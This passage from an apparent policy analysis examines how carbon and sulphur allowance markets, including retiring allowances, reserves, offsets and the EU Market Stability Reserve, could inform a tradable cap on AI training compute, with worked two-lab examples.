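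Free allocation works worse for compute because use grows so fast that past use is soon out of date. Suppose two labs use the same amount of compute in the baseline year, then one lab's demand quadruples each year and the other's doubles. After two years, the slower-growing lab accounts for a fifth of their combined demand but still receives half of their free allowances. Chip ownership would be the nearest equivalent to boiler capacity, but labs expand their chip stocks rapidly and rent many of the chips they use.

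Auctions avoid this, and American carbon markets show that governments can run them on a large scale. RGGI's states auction nearly all their allowances. Their September 2026 auction cleared at $37.65 and was the first to raise more than $1 billion (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*). California and Quebec's joint auction in February 2026 sold 54.9 million current allowances at $27.94 each (S&P Global, 2026, *ET Highlights*), or about $1.5 billion in total.

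### Offsets

An offset lets a firm emit more than its allowances cover by paying somebody outside the scheme to emit less. For example, a power company might pay a landowner not to cut down a forest. Total emissions stay the same only if the landowner would otherwise have cut it down. The regulator has to guess whether that is true, and both the buyer and the seller profit if it overestimates how much forest would have been lost. Christoph lists questionable offsets among the main problems of carbon markets.

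In the two-lab market, suppose the regulator accepts offsets for 20 units, but half of them come from people who had no plans to train anything. The labs use 120 units instead of 100, while use elsewhere falls by only 10. Overall compute use rises by 10 units, even though both labs followed the rules.

Compute offsets would be harder to verify than forest offsets, because an inspector can count trees but training plans are secret and change from month to month. They would also be less necessary, because a regulator could require every large developer to take part in the market. Carbon markets accept offsets partly because farms and forests offer cheap cuts that are difficult to bring under a cap. Labs might still ask for credits in return for funding safety research. These credits would raise total compute, just as bad offsets raise total emissions, and nobody knows how much compute to credit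 for a given piece of research.

### When governments change the rules

The sulphur dioxide market worked well for a decade and then collapsed. Congress created it to protect forests and lakes from acid rain, but scientists later learned that sulphur dioxide does far more harm by forming fine particles that damage people's health. Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's benefits at $59–116 billion a year, more than 95% of them from better health, against costs of $0.5–2 billion. This was a good reason to tighten the cap, but the law gave the EPA no power to do so.

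In 2005 the EPA tried another approach, issuing a rule that would make plants in many eastern states surrender three allowances per ton instead of one. Firms could save existing allowances for the new scheme, and the price climbed above $1,200 that year, partly because of two hurricanes and damaged railway lines. Several states and power companies sued. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down because the law required each state to stop its pollution from spoiling its neighbours' air, and unlimited trading couldn't guarantee that. The price fell from $315 to $115 in a day.

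The replacement rule, issued in 2011, gave each state its own cap and restricted trading between states. Plants then had to cut emissions whether or not they held federal allowances, so hardly anyone needed to buy them. At the 2012 auction, allowances sold for 56 cents. The air kept getting cleaner, but anyone who had bought allowances at the peak had lost almost all the money they spent on them. Compute allowances could lose their value in the same way if a government also licensed large training runs and the licences became so strict that labs had allowances to spare.

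Other schemes have changed less. EU prices fell to about €70 in February 2026 after Italy, Germany and others called for reform. In October, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to raise the limit on the scheme's reserve from 400 million allowances to 700 million. Allowances above the limit become invalid. Virginia left RGGI and rejoined it in July 2026.

Price limits also change how many allowances are for sale. California's February auction cleared at the 2026 minimum price, which S&P Global attributes partly to the return of allowances that went unsold in 2025. RGGI has a reserve of extra allowances that it releases when prices get high. *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas* (Caiazza, 2026) argues that the reserve isn't working, since allowance futures traded above $47 in November even though the states had found another 5.7 million allowances to add to two auctions. The states plan to cut the cap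 every year from 2027 to 2033, each time by more than 10% of its 2025 level, and Caiazza estimates that firms' banked allowances could run out as early as 2032.

Rules for compute are harder to keep stable than rules for sulphur. Evidence about what AI can do changes much faster, and the US order that would have made companies report large training runs lasted little more than a year. A compute law should let its regulator tighten the cap, a power the EPA lacked, through a published procedure and with some notice. Labs would still lobby against the cap, and because demand is growing so fast, each year they would have more to gain from weakening it.

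### A market with very few traders

Surat's market had more than 150 plants, and only about 1% of them received more than 4.5% of the allowances. The regulator barred plants from holding more than 3% of the total or one and a half times their initial allocation, whichever was greater. In a compute market with eight frontier labs, the average share would be 12.5%, so a 3% limit would be impossible. Thin trading would be a much bigger problem there than it was in Surat.

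A market can still work with few traders. In the two-lab example, lab A is the only buyer. If it took into account that buying more would raise the price, it would buy about 13 allowances instead of 20 and pay about $23 million each instead of $30 million. The labs would still get almost 90% of the possible gain from trading.

Rivalry could do more damage. Suppose B also loses $20 million in business to A for every allowance it sells, while A has little to fear from B, the smaller lab. B would then sell only 10 allowances, at $40 million each. If the loss were $40 million per allowance, B wouldn't sell any, and the labs would be back where they were without trading. A thin market therefore raises the cost of meeting the cap, but total training stays at 100 units.

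RGGI has eased the shortage of traders by letting outsiders buy allowances. Caiazza's *The RGGI Dilemma* reports that firms with no emissions to cover bought 35–47% of the allowances over six recent auctions. Most of them presumably hope to sell at a profit. In a compute market, a new lab could buy from such investors instead of its competitors, although a rich investor could also corner a market this small.

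## Can an outsider buy allowances and retire them, and who has done so?

An outsider who buys allowances can resell them or retire them, which prevents anyone from ever using them. People have bought pollution allowances to retire them since 1993. Where governments publish totals, private owners have retired less than 1% of the market.

### How to retire an allowance

In the US Acid Rain Program, any person or organisation may open a "general account", which holds allowances but isn't tied to a power plant. EPA's *Frequent Questions about Allowance Markets* lists brokers, municipalities, environmental groups and private citizens among the participants. A newcomer fills in an account form and an electronic signature agreement, then buys from another holder, through a broker or at the yearly auction. An outsider bidding at the auction used to send a bid form with a certified cheque, letter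 of credit or wire transfer, according to EPA's *Annual Auction*.

The buyer could then keep the allowance, since Acid Rain allowances never expire. But the owner could later sell it, or go bankrupt and leave creditors to sell it. A guide from the EPA (2020) lists a safer option, "voluntary surrender", for holders who want to give up allowances for reasons other than compliance or enforcement. The EPA takes these allowances out of circulation by moving them into a special account.

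The EU must cancel allowances on request, and California also accepts volunteered allowances. Del Villar (2025) reports that anyone can buy and retire allowances in the main carbon markets and considers RGGI the cheapest place to do it. The source, *Buy and Retire Polluters' Rights to Emit CO2*, is a forum post that recommends the practice to donors. An RGGI allowance cost about $20 in mid-2025, and the price had almost doubled by the September 2026 auction.

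An allowance doesn't give its buyer a permanent claim against the government. Under the EPA's rules it isn't a property right, and Schwartz argues that regulators should avoid even calling permits "rights", so that holders don't expect compensation when the rules change. This matters more to someone who wants an allowance to stay unused forever than to a power company that will use it soon.

A group that held allowances without retiring them could have lost them or had them replaced when the EPA changed its markets. EPA records show that when the agency replaced one nitrogen oxide market with another, it converted some unused allowances into new ones and ended others. Later it removed some banked allowances and reissued them with a later start date. It also restored allowances it had deducted to close a programme, after the replacement was put on hold.

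### The people who bought sulphur allowances

del Villar traces the idea to David Webster, a Cleveland lawyer who founded a group in 1992 to buy allowances and keep them from polluters. Webster's group, first known as the National Healthy Air License Exchange and later as the Clean Air Conservancy, made 1,115 bids at the EPA's auction in March 1993. It won one allowance, for $350, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists Chalk Up Pollution for Clean Air* (1993).

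Webster hoped that nonprofit groups would eventually own 10% of the available allowances. At that auction's average price of about $143, a tenth of the 8.7 million allowances issued for 1995 would have cost $124 million. Jim Evans of the Edison Electric Institute, the power companies' trade group, told the newspaper that a single allowance was "maybe something nice to hang on the wall" and that buyers would do better to scrap old cars.

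By the mid-1990s, retiring allowances had become popular with schools. E Magazine's *Buying High, Selling Low* describes an auction with as many buyers from high-school ecology clubs and environmental groups as from utilities. But the utilities bought allowances for thousands of tons, and the energy trader Enron alone bought 71% of the allowances in one sale.

The results of the EPA's *1999 SO2 Allowance Auction* list every winner. The Acid Rain Retirement Fund bought 13 allowances, and the Clean Air Conservancy bought 40 that polluters couldn't have used before 2006. Other winners included an elementary school, two groups of environmental law students and the Democrats of Amherst, New Hampshire. Together these small buyers won about 80 of the 275,010 allowances sold, while American Electric Power won 196,369.

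Small buyers paid more per allowance than utilities. Each winner paid its own bid, so anyone who wanted to be sure of getting one allowance had to bid well above the likely cut-off. The Acid Rain Retirement Fund paid $230 each when the lowest winning bid was $200.55. Birney Elementary paid $220.51 each for allowances usable from 2006, which American Electric Power bought for as little as $167.55. At the 2008 auction, according to the EPA, the Acid Rain Retirement Fund bought 10 allowances at $478 each, Ithaca College bought two, and Bates College and a Cornell class bought one each.

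Far more allowances came from gifts and lawsuits than from bidding. In March 1993 Northeast Utilities, New England's largest electricity company, gave the American Lung Association 10,000 allowances, which the charity valued at $3 million. Webster hoped that tax deductions would persuade other power companies to do the same.

The Adirondack Council, which defends a large park in upstate New York that acid rain had badly damaged, was a less likely participant. In 1993 it was suing the EPA, and opponents of the market feared that trading would let Midwestern power plants keep burning high-sulphur coal. By 2011 the council had retired nearly 10,000 allowances, according to North Country Now's *Adirondack Council receives 1,925 air pollution allowances from Ohio coal plant* (2011). A power company donated some, and others came from government enforcement. Dayton Power and Light gave up the 1,925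 in the headline to settle a Sierra Club lawsuit over an Ohio coal plant, and the council promised to hold them in trust forever.

The best figure for the whole market is from 1995, when private individuals and environmental groups retired about 36,000 of the 8.7 million allowances issued, or 0.4%, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Allowances*. If that count includes the lung association's gift, that one donation made up more than a quarter of the retired allowances. Power plants had another 3.4 million allowances they didn't need that year, so the purchases didn't necessarily reduce emissions.

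Allowances have since become almost free, selling for a cent each in 2025, according to del Villar. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* offered 250,000 allowances, which would have cost $2,500 at that price, but received no bids.

### Cancelling carbon allowances in Europe

European charities such as Compensators, in Germany, collect donations, buy EU allowances and have them cancelled. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) counts only 739,044 allowances cancelled under the directive's provision for this from 2013 to 2025. Companies, ships and aircraft in the scheme emitted 19.57 billion tonnes over roughly the same period, so holders cancelled about one allowance for every 26,500 that polluters needed.

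One reason for the low share may be that European power companies have to buy their allowances, while most American ones received theirs free. A company with many free allowances can donate a large number of them without spending cash.

Governments have more money than charities, but they can easily back out, as Sweden did. In 2016 its state-owned power company, Vattenfall, was selling its German lignite business, and critics could expect the new owner to keep burning the coal. The Swedish government promised to spend 300 million kronor a year from 2018 to 2040 on buying and cancelling EU allowances, a total of about €734 million, according to Carbon Pulse's *Sweden unveils plan to buy and cancel €734 mln* (2016). In May 2018 it dropped the plan and put the money into cleaner technology for Swedish industry, according to Carbon Pulse's *Sweden scraps EUA cancellation plan, to spend funds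 on innovation instead* (2018). At the 2025 average price, the annual budget would have bought about 400,000 allowances, more than half the total that all holders cancelled in 13 years.

An EU government can also retire allowances without buying any, by holding back some of those it was going to auction. The directive permits this when national policy closes a power station. The plant no longer needs allowances, but the allowances it would have bought are still there for somebody else. (In the Acid Rain Program, a permanently closed generating unit even goes on receiving free ones.)

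Germany was the first country to use this rule. After the energy company RWE closed two coal-fired units in 2022, Germany planned to cancel 12.3 million allowances between 2025 and 2030, according to the commodity news site Czapp. That is almost 17 times as many as all private holders had cancelled, and the allowances would have sold for about €900 million at the 2025 average price. Germany had kept 514,000 allowances out of the auctions by the end of 2025, according to the Commission's figures.

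In November 2025 Germany gave notice of another cancellation, covering 14 installations where generating capacity closed in 2024. EU Reporter's *Notification by Germany of voluntary cancellation for plants closed in 2024* (2026) describes the procedure. The government first names the plants, the method of calculation and the maximum number of allowances. By 31 May of each year in which it plans to cancel any, it announces the exact number. It cancels them between September and December, so other companies have at least three months' warning.

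EU countries gave up another 37 million allowances between 2021 and 2025, but they did so to help meet national targets for emissions that the carbon market doesn't cover. Giving up allowances let a country emit more from those sources, so these cancellations worked more like a swap.

| Who retired allowances | Period | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US individuals and environmental groups | 1995 | About 36,000 | 0.4% of allowances issued |
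| Small buyers at the EPA's auction (presumably to retire) | 1999 | About 80 | 0.03% of allowances sold |
| EU holders who asked for cancellation | 2013–25 | 739,044 | 0.004% of emissions |
| Germany, after closing power plants | To the end of 2025 | 514,000 | 0.003% of emissions |

### Permits that the owner has to use

Governments don't always let people buy rights to a public resource and leave it unused. In 2016 the writer Terry Tempest Williams bought oil leases on public land in Utah, planning to keep the oil in the ground. The Bureau of Land Management, which runs most such leasing, cancelled the purchase. Legal Planet's *Science article argues that conservation should be allowed to pay* (2021) uses the case to introduce a wider problem, which is that groups that want to leave trees standing or keep cattle off a public range can't bid for the timber or the grazing.

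Rules like these are called "use it or lose it". An oil company has to develop its lease, and a rancher who stops grazing can lose the permit to someone who will graze. In the western US, people traditionally acquired a right to river water by diverting it and putting it to "beneficial use". Leaving the water in the river for the fish didn't count.

*Allow "nonuse rights" to conserve natural resources* (Leonard, Regan and colleagues, 2021) proposes changing these laws so that conservation groups can compete for public resources and leave them unused. Leonard told ASU News (*Rethinking resources and conservation*, 2021) that the laws date from the 19th and early 20th centuries, when the country had different priorities. The laws favour extraction even if a conservation group would pay more than the oil company or the rancher, so the group has to lobby for the land's protection instead of buying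 the lease.

PolicyEd's *Nonuse Rights*, a summary of the argument, explains that legislators wrote the old rules to discourage waste and prevent speculation. Without a duty to develop, a company could leave an oilfield unused to keep it from a competitor or to wait for higher prices. A government that earns royalties on each barrel also loses money when nobody drills. Nonuse rights would therefore need either a way to tell conservation groups from hoarders or a price high enough that the government would accept both.

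Pollution markets have mostly avoided this problem because legislators created them to reduce an activity. Leaving a sulphur allowance unused, if anything, helps the Acid Rain Program, whereas leaving an oil lease unused defeats the purpose of oil leasing. Schwartz therefore recommends opening the markets to members of the public so that they can retire allowances.

Fishing is somewhere in between. Many US fisheries have a total catch limit divided into tradable shares, and the owner of a share doesn't always have to fish. Schwartz reports that small red snapper fishers resent the "sea lords" who own shares and lease them to others. Conservation groups have also bought fishing rights. In the 2000s The Nature Conservancy bought trawling permits on California's central coast, then leased fishing rights to local crews who agreed to fish in less damaging ways.

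A buyer of compute allowances could copy this by lending them only to labs that accepted outside evaluations or stronger security. Labs would train as much as before, but more of that training would meet the buyer's conditions. This might appeal to a donor who worries more about careless labs than about the total amount of training.

### What a compute scheme would have to allow

A compute scheme could end up on either side of this divide. If legislators thought of it as a limit on something dangerous, they would probably treat an unused allowance as harmless or welcome. If they thought of it as a way to share out a valuable national resource, they might expect every allowance to produce some training. To protect retirement, the law would need clauses like these:

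- Any person or organisation may open an account, bid at auctions and buy from other holders.
- The regulator must cancel an allowance whenever its holder asks, and must publish its serial number in a register of cancellations.
- The regulator may not fine a holder for leaving an allowance unused, or take the allowance away before its normal expiry date.
- The regulator may not issue a replacement for a cancelled allowance, and any later scheme must honour the cancellation.

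The first clause would have little effect if allowances came in very large units. Fernhill's allowances covered 10²⁴ FLOP and cost at least $500,000 each, more than an elementary school could afford. If buyers could purchase a thousandth of one, they would pay $500, about what the Acid Rain Retirement Fund paid for one ton of sulphur dioxide in 2008.

A public cancellation register would let donors check that a charity had cancelled the allowances it said it had. Most of the technology already exists in the sulphur market, where the EPA gives every allowance a serial number and publishes each transfer. When the EPA published an online list of groups that retired allowances, it told readers to research the groups first because it did not review their operations. The register would spare donors much of that research.

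The third clause is the one a regulator is most likely to leave out, perhaps without meaning to affect retirement. An obvious remedy for hoarding is to confiscate any allowances that a lab doesn't use within a year, but that would also stop outsiders from retiring allowances by holding them. A holding limit would avoid this side effect. So would a rule that penalised labs for unused allowances but exempted any they cancelled, since hoarders normally want to keep the option of using or selling them later.

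An ordinary expiry date is less of a problem. If every allowance lasts two years, an outsider can prevent one from being used by holding it until it expires, provided the regulator doesn't put expired allowances back on sale. California returns some unsold allowances to later auctions. If a compute regulator did the same with expired ones, holding an allowance would only delay its use. To retire it, the outsider would have to cancel it before it expired.

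The fourth clause is harder to write, because a government could raise next year's cap without mentioning retirement. Schwartz suggests, for other reasons, that regulators give out percentages of the cap, as many fisheries do with the catch. This might also make retirement last longer. Someone who retired a permanent 1% share of a compute cap would remove 10 units from a cap of 1,000, and 20 if the government doubled the cap. Someone who retired 10 ordinary allowances would remove 10 units in either case. But permanent shares would cost much more, and labs would resist any rule that let outsiders shrink every future cap.

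### Why a government might refuse

The main objection would probably be to foreign buyers. Suppose eight labs each needed 300 allowances a year, as Fernhill did, and each allowance cost $600,000. Buying a tenth of the 2,400 allowances would cost $144 million before the purchases pushed up the price. A government that wanted another country's AI industry to fall behind might consider that a low price.

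The regulator could restrict accounts to domestic citizens and organisations, but a foreign government could get around this by funding a local charity or setting up a company. The regulator would therefore also have to ask large buyers where their money came from. A ban on foreign money would also exclude sincere donors abroad, who may have just as much to fear from a dangerous model.

A government might refuse even domestic buyers on national security grounds. If its armed forces and intelligence agencies relied on the labs' newest models, officials might not want a private charity to decide how much training the labs could do. They could set aside allowances for defence work and let outsiders bid for the rest, or exempt defence work from the cap, though an exemption would make the total amount of training compute less certain.

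Another fear is that outsiders could retire enough allowances to severely restrict the industry. Evans could dismiss this in 1993 because a typical utility held tens or even hundreds of thousands of allowances and the environmentalists had one each. At the prices above, a year's supply of compute allowances would cost $1.4 billion. The price would rise long before anyone bought them all, but a few billionaires could plausibly retire a large share. Officials might reasonably object that voters had chosen a cap of 2,400 allowances and that the richest opponents of AI should not be able to lower it.

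A limit on holdings wouldn't prevent this, because a cancelled allowance leaves the buyer's account and makes room for another. The regulator would need a separate limit on retirement, such as 2% of the cap each year. That would be five times the share that Americans retired in the sulphur market in 1995, but well short of Webster's 10%. The regulator could also require notice, as the EU does with Germany, so that a lab halfway through a long training run didn't suddenly find that the allowances it was counting on were gone.

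If a government barred outsiders from the market, they could still pay a lab to retire some of its own allowances, as long as the law let labs do so. Lawsuits might also lead to retirements. Dayton Power and Light gave up its 1,925 allowances as part of a settlement, and a lab that had broken a safety law could agree to do the same.

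## When does retiring an allowance reduce use under the cap?

If an outsider retires 10 allowances, the labs can't use them, but the labs' compute use may not fall. The regulator might sell extra allowances when the price rises, or the labs might have had 10 to spare. Economists can calculate how much use falls from how strongly the labs' demand for allowances and the supply of allowances each respond to price.

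### Where ten retired allowances go

Let D(p) be the number of units the labs want to use when an allowance costs p. Let S(p) be the number of allowances on offer at that price, and R the number an outsider retires. The price settles where the labs' use and the retired allowances together take up the whole supply:

D(p) + R = S(p)

At the old price the labs are now R allowances short, so they bid the price up. Each $1 million increase reduces what they want by |D′| units and, if supply responds to price, adds S′ allowances. The price stops rising once the two responses add up to R, which takes an increase of R / (S′ + |D′|). Use therefore falls by

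R × |D′| / (S′ + |D′|)

In the two-lab market, each lab gives up one unit for every $1 million the price rises, so |D′| is 2. If the regulator issues 100 allowances whatever the price, S′ is zero and the fraction is 1. Retiring 10 allowances then cuts use from 100 units to 90 and raises the price from $30 million to $35 million.

Now suppose the regulator issues two more allowances for every $1 million the price rises above $30 million. The fraction is 2/(2 + 2), or a half. The price rises only to $32.5 million, the regulator issues five extra allowances, and use falls to 95. If the regulator instead promises to sell as many allowances as anyone wants at $30 million, the labs buy replacements for all 10 retired allowances and use stays at 100.

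| Supply rule | Price before and after ($ million) | Use before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 100 | 30 → 35 | 100 → 90 |
| Two more allowances per $1 million | 30 → 32.5 | 100 → 95 |
| Unlimited sales at $30 million | 30 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Fixed cap of 170 | 0 → 0 | 160 → 160 |

In the last row the cap doesn't bind. The labs want only 160 units even when allowances are free, so the outsider has retired 10 that nobody needed. Retiring 20 would leave 150 and cut use by 10. Del Villar sees an opportunity, since somebody could retire a surplus cheaply and make allowances scarce again. That would be difficult in practice, because holders would raise their prices once they realised a buyer meant to clear the whole surplus.

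The effect of retirement also depends on how much labs respond to price. If each $1 million increase reduced their combined demand by only half a unit, |D′| would be 0.5. Under a fixed cap, retiring 10 allowances would still cut use by 10 units, though the price would rise by $20 million. With the responsive supply in the second row, use would fall by only two units. A price-responsive supply therefore weakens the effect of retirement most when labs respond least to price, which could well be the case in a race to build better AI.

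### The waterbed effect

People in carbon markets first encountered this problem when demand for allowances fell. Suppose lab B, out of caution, uses 10 fewer units of compute than it otherwise would at any given price. With a fixed cap of 100, this lowers the allowance price to $25 million, and lab A expands its use, so the total is still 100. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part makes another rise. Because of this effect, a country that closes a coal plant may not reduce Europe's emissions.

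With a responsive supply, B's restraint does reduce the total. The lower price means that the regulator issues fewer allowances, and use falls by

R × S′ / (S′ + |D′|)

where R is now the number of units B gives up. This fraction and the one for retirement add up to 1. Under a fixed cap, retirement has its full effect and restraint has none. Under unlimited sales at a fixed price, it is the other way round.

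A lab can therefore reduce total use under any of the supply rules by cutting its own training and retiring the allowances it would have used. If B gives up 10 units and also retires 10 allowances, demand for allowances doesn't change, so neither does the price, and total use falls by 10 in every row of the table. The EU rule that lets a government cancel allowances when it closes a power station works the same way. An outside donor can't do this alone, because it has no training to give up, but it could pay a lab to do both.

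This also explains why some economists recommend a supply rule that would make retirement less effective. In a blog post on the European market, Bruninx and Ovaere argue that adjusting supply according to price avoids the waterbed effect for other climate policies. Perino, Willner and colleagues want the EU to replace its current adjustment, which depends on how many allowances firms have banked, with one based on price. In the two-lab market, a price-based rule reduces the waterbed effect but eliminates it only if the price can't move at all. If governments expect to reduce compute use mainly through other policies, that is a good reason to adopt such a rule, although retiring allowances will then achieve less.

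### What does a positive price prove?

According to del Villar, retiring an allowance prevents exactly one tonne of emissions if the cap is fixed, polluters have little or no access to offsets, the regulator measures emissions accurately, and allowances are scarce. Del Villar uses the price to test for scarcity. Polluters value allowances only because they need them, so if there were more than enough, the price would fall to about zero.

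The commenter jackva, who used to work on RGGI for the International Carbon Action Partnership, disagreed. jackva wrote that RGGI's cap might not effectively bind and that retiring an allowance there didn't always reduce emissions one for one. Del Villar replied that power plants had been willing to buy every allowance for $20 at the latest auction, so they presumably planned to use them all.

Del Villar is right that a price near zero reveals a surplus. But a positive price doesn't rule out a surplus, because it can reflect a possible future shortage. Suppose labs have more allowances than they need this year and can bank the rest. They think there is a 30% chance that a strict cap next year will make an allowance worth $100 million, and a 70% chance that it will be worth nothing. Ignoring interest, an allowance costs $30 million today, the same as in the market with a binding cap, but retiring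 one would reduce expected use by only about 0.3 units.

The EU market was in roughly this position for years. Its annual supply of allowances began to exceed emissions in 2009, and firms banked a large surplus. According to *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve*, the price of allowances stayed above zero only because firms expected the cap to bind eventually.

RGGI's auctions are also inconclusive, since investors with no emissions have been buying a third or more of the allowances. But the price has nearly doubled since the exchange, so del Villar's case looks stronger on scarcity alone than it did in 2025.

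The US sulphur dioxide market shows how retiring an allowance can fail to reduce emissions by the full amount it covers. If an allowance hadn't been retired in 1995, a power plant would probably have banked it. Some banked allowances did cover emissions later, but after the replacement rule of 2011, plants had far more than they could use, and the price fell to almost nothing. Because allowances never expired, an extra one in 1995 would most likely have meant one more worthless allowance at the end. Retirements may have raised the price slightly in the meantime and so reduced emissions a little, but probably by much less than the amount the retired allowances covered. Del Villar accepts that retired allowances lose their impact if polluters end up with more than they need before a scheme closes.

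A minimum auction price separates price from scarcity more directly, because allowances can't sell for less than the minimum even when some go unsold. When each unit became worth $20 million less to the two labs and the minimum price was $20 million, the labs used 80 units and left 20 allowances unsold. If an outsider spends $200 million to buy and retire 10 of those 20, the labs still use 80 units, because the 10 allowances would otherwise have stayed with the regulator.

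If the regulator later re-offers unsold allowances, as California does with some of its carbon allowances, buying one to retire it may still reduce use in a later year. A buyer in California would want to know how many allowances went unsold and when the state would offer them again.

### Reserves, offsets and fines

Few governments promise unlimited allowances at a fixed price, but many keep a limited reserve that they release when the price gets high. Suppose the regulator in the two-lab market has four extra allowances to sell at $32 million, and an outsider retires 10 allowances one at a time. Retiring the first four raises the price from $30 million to $32 million and cuts use to 96. Retiring the next four has no effect, because the regulator replaces each one from the reserve. Retiring the last two raises the price to $33 million and cuts use to 94.

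Most retirements still reduce use when the reserve is limited. An outsider who buys and retires allowances reduces use by the full amount retired if the price is well below the price that triggers the reserve, or if the reserve has already run out. Retirement fails to reduce use only when it causes the regulator to release allowances that would otherwise have stayed in the reserve.

RGGI has a reserve of this kind. If electricity demand is high enough to empty the reserve anyway, retiring an RGGI allowance still cuts emissions by a tonne. But the states have been adding allowances to auctions as prices climbed, and a buyer can't know whether they will do it again. California combines limited reserves with a ceiling price, at which the state will sell polluters as many allowances as they need to comply. Retiring an allowance would not reduce emissions when the price is at the ceiling. But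 California's February 2026 auction cleared at the minimum price, so unsold allowances were a more pressing concern than the ceiling.

The EU's main carbon market also has a price trigger, which releases 75 million extra allowances if the price at least doubles, according to Income Magazine's *Statele UE susțin modificarea pieței certificatelor de poluare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. In a second market, for heating and road fuel, due to open in 2028, the EU will release 40 million allowances, twice the number it first planned, when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices (The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*). Retiring a few thousand allowances is very unlikely to trigger either release, but the expected loss isn't zero, because a release would add so many allowances.

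Offsets can act as another reserve. Del Villar reports that polluters can cover all of their emissions with offsets in New Zealand, 8% in Québec and 5% in California, but none in the EU, the UK or RGGI. If labs could buy unlimited offsets at $30 million each, they would replace every retired allowance with one. If they could buy only five, at $32 million each, retiring 10 allowances would cut the labs' use by only five units. Total use would still fall by 10 units if the offsets were genuine, because others would use five fewer units, but it would fall by only 7.5 if half the offsets were bogus.

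A fine acts as a price ceiling if a lab that pays it no longer owes the missing allowances. Adding them to the number the lab must surrender the next year protects both the cap and the effect of retiring allowances.

### Allowances that follow output

Retiring allowances has an odd effect under the formula Bornstein and Bedi propose, in which the regulator issues allowances for electricity in proportion to the compute each company uses. In their scheme, two companies each run 100 units of compute. The efficient one needs 0.8 allowances per unit and the other needs 1.2, while the regulator gives each company one per unit. Together they need 200 allowances and receive 200.

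When an outsider retires 10 allowances, the price rises. The efficient company expands because it has 0.2 allowances to sell for every unit of compute it runs. Its rival shrinks because it has to buy 0.2 per unit. If free allowances depend on the same year's use, and the two companies respond equally strongly to the price, the market clears when the efficient company runs 125 units and its rival runs 75. Together they then need 190 allowances, which is the number left after the outsider retires 10.

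Retirement has saved 10 units of electricity, which Bornstein and Bedi would welcome, but the companies still use 200 units of compute between them. If the companies differed in how they respond to price, total compute could rise or fall.

Retiring an allowance loses some of its effect when the total number of allowances grows with output. Dividing a fixed total according to last year's use would distort the labs' decisions, but retirement would still have its full effect because any extra allowance for one lab would come out of another's share.

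### How Europe punctured the waterbed

The EU's Market Stability Reserve responds to the number of unused allowances rather than the price. It started in 2019 to deal with the large surplus that firms had banked. The European Commission explains the current rules, which work like this:

1. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation at the end of December. These are the allowances firms and others could still use, so the count leaves out any that polluters have surrendered or that owners have cancelled.
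2. If there are more than 1,096 million, the EU holds back 24% of that number from auctions over 12 months, starting in September, and puts them in the reserve.
3. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it holds back the excess over 833 million.
4. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve and auctions them.
5. If the reserve itself contains more than 400 million allowances, the excess becomes invalid at the start of the next year.

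At the end of 2025 there were 1,023 million allowances in circulation, so the EU is putting about 190 million into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027.

Because the EU destroys some of the allowances in the reserve, the total amount firms can emit now depends on their own behavior. If the EU instead auctioned all of those allowances later, the reserve would change when firms emitted but not how much. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) describes the long-term cap as a function of past and future market outcomes. If a country closes a coal plant while the reserve is filling up, the plant's unused allowances add to the number in circulation. More allowances then go into the reserve and the EU destroys more of them, so the closure reduces Europe's total emissions.

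At the 24% rate, this happens gradually. If firms have one more unused allowance, the EU auctions 0.24 fewer the next year. That leaves 0.76 extra in circulation, and the EU cuts the following year's auctions by 24% of that. After six years, about 81% of the original allowance has gone into the reserve. *An Endogenous Emission Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2020) cites Perino's estimate that cutting demand by one tonne in 2018 would reduce total emissions by 0.4–0.8 tonnes.

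The more this mechanism reduces emissions after a coal closure, the less retiring an allowance reduces them. Cancelling an allowance leaves one fewer in circulation, so the EU holds back fewer from auction and later destroys fewer. The tonnes prevented by emitting one tonne less and by cancelling one allowance still add up to one, because a firm that does both leaves the number in circulation unchanged. Perino's estimate therefore implies that cancelling an allowance in 2018 would have prevented only 0.2–0.6 tonnes. The German charity Compensators seems to have recognised the problem early. In a November 2017 notice that Perino cites, it announced that it had temporarily stopped deleting allowances.

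### What happens to an allowance cancelled now

The market is currently in the middle range, where the effect is stronger. Cancelling an allowance in December 2026 lowers the year-end count by one. If the count is still between 833 million and 1,096 million, the EU will auction one extra allowance between September 2027 and August 2028. Firms get back the cancelled allowance, and the reserve has one fewer.

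The effect then depends on what the EU would have done with the allowance now missing from the reserve. If the EU would have invalidated it, the donor has not reduced emissions. If the EU would have auctioned it in the late 2030s, emissions fall by one tonne, but only then.

The 2026 reform therefore matters to anyone who retires allowances. In April the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances. National governments wanted no invalidation until 2030 and a limit of 800 million from 2031. The October compromise kept invalidation, with the new limit of 700 million. The European Parliament approved it on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, but governments still had to adopt it formally (Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*).

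The reserve contained 400 million allowances at the start of 2026 and should contain about 647 million by the end. The old limit would have made 247 million of them invalid in January 2027, but the new one won't invalidate any then. Another 127 million are due to be added by the end of August 2027, bringing the reserve to about 774 million, so invalidation would probably resume in January 2028. Cancelling an allowance in late 2026 would therefore mostly prevent another from being invalidated, and the roughly €75 the donor paid would achieve very little.

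The Commission's original proposal would have been better for donors. Without invalidation, the reserve would eventually return every allowance to the market, so each cancelled allowance would ultimately cut emissions by one tonne, though this might take a long time. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026) estimates that the reserve will keep taking in allowances until about 2030 and start releasing them around 2035. Without invalidation, it would run out in 2042 instead of 2038.

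The EU could also fix the problem by counting privately cancelled allowances as if they were still in circulation. It already does this for the 37 million allowances that countries gave up to help meet their other climate targets, so those cancellations don't reduce the number it holds back from auctions. Under the same rule, a donor who cancelled an allowance would no longer cause the EU to auction another.

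### Buying now and cancelling later

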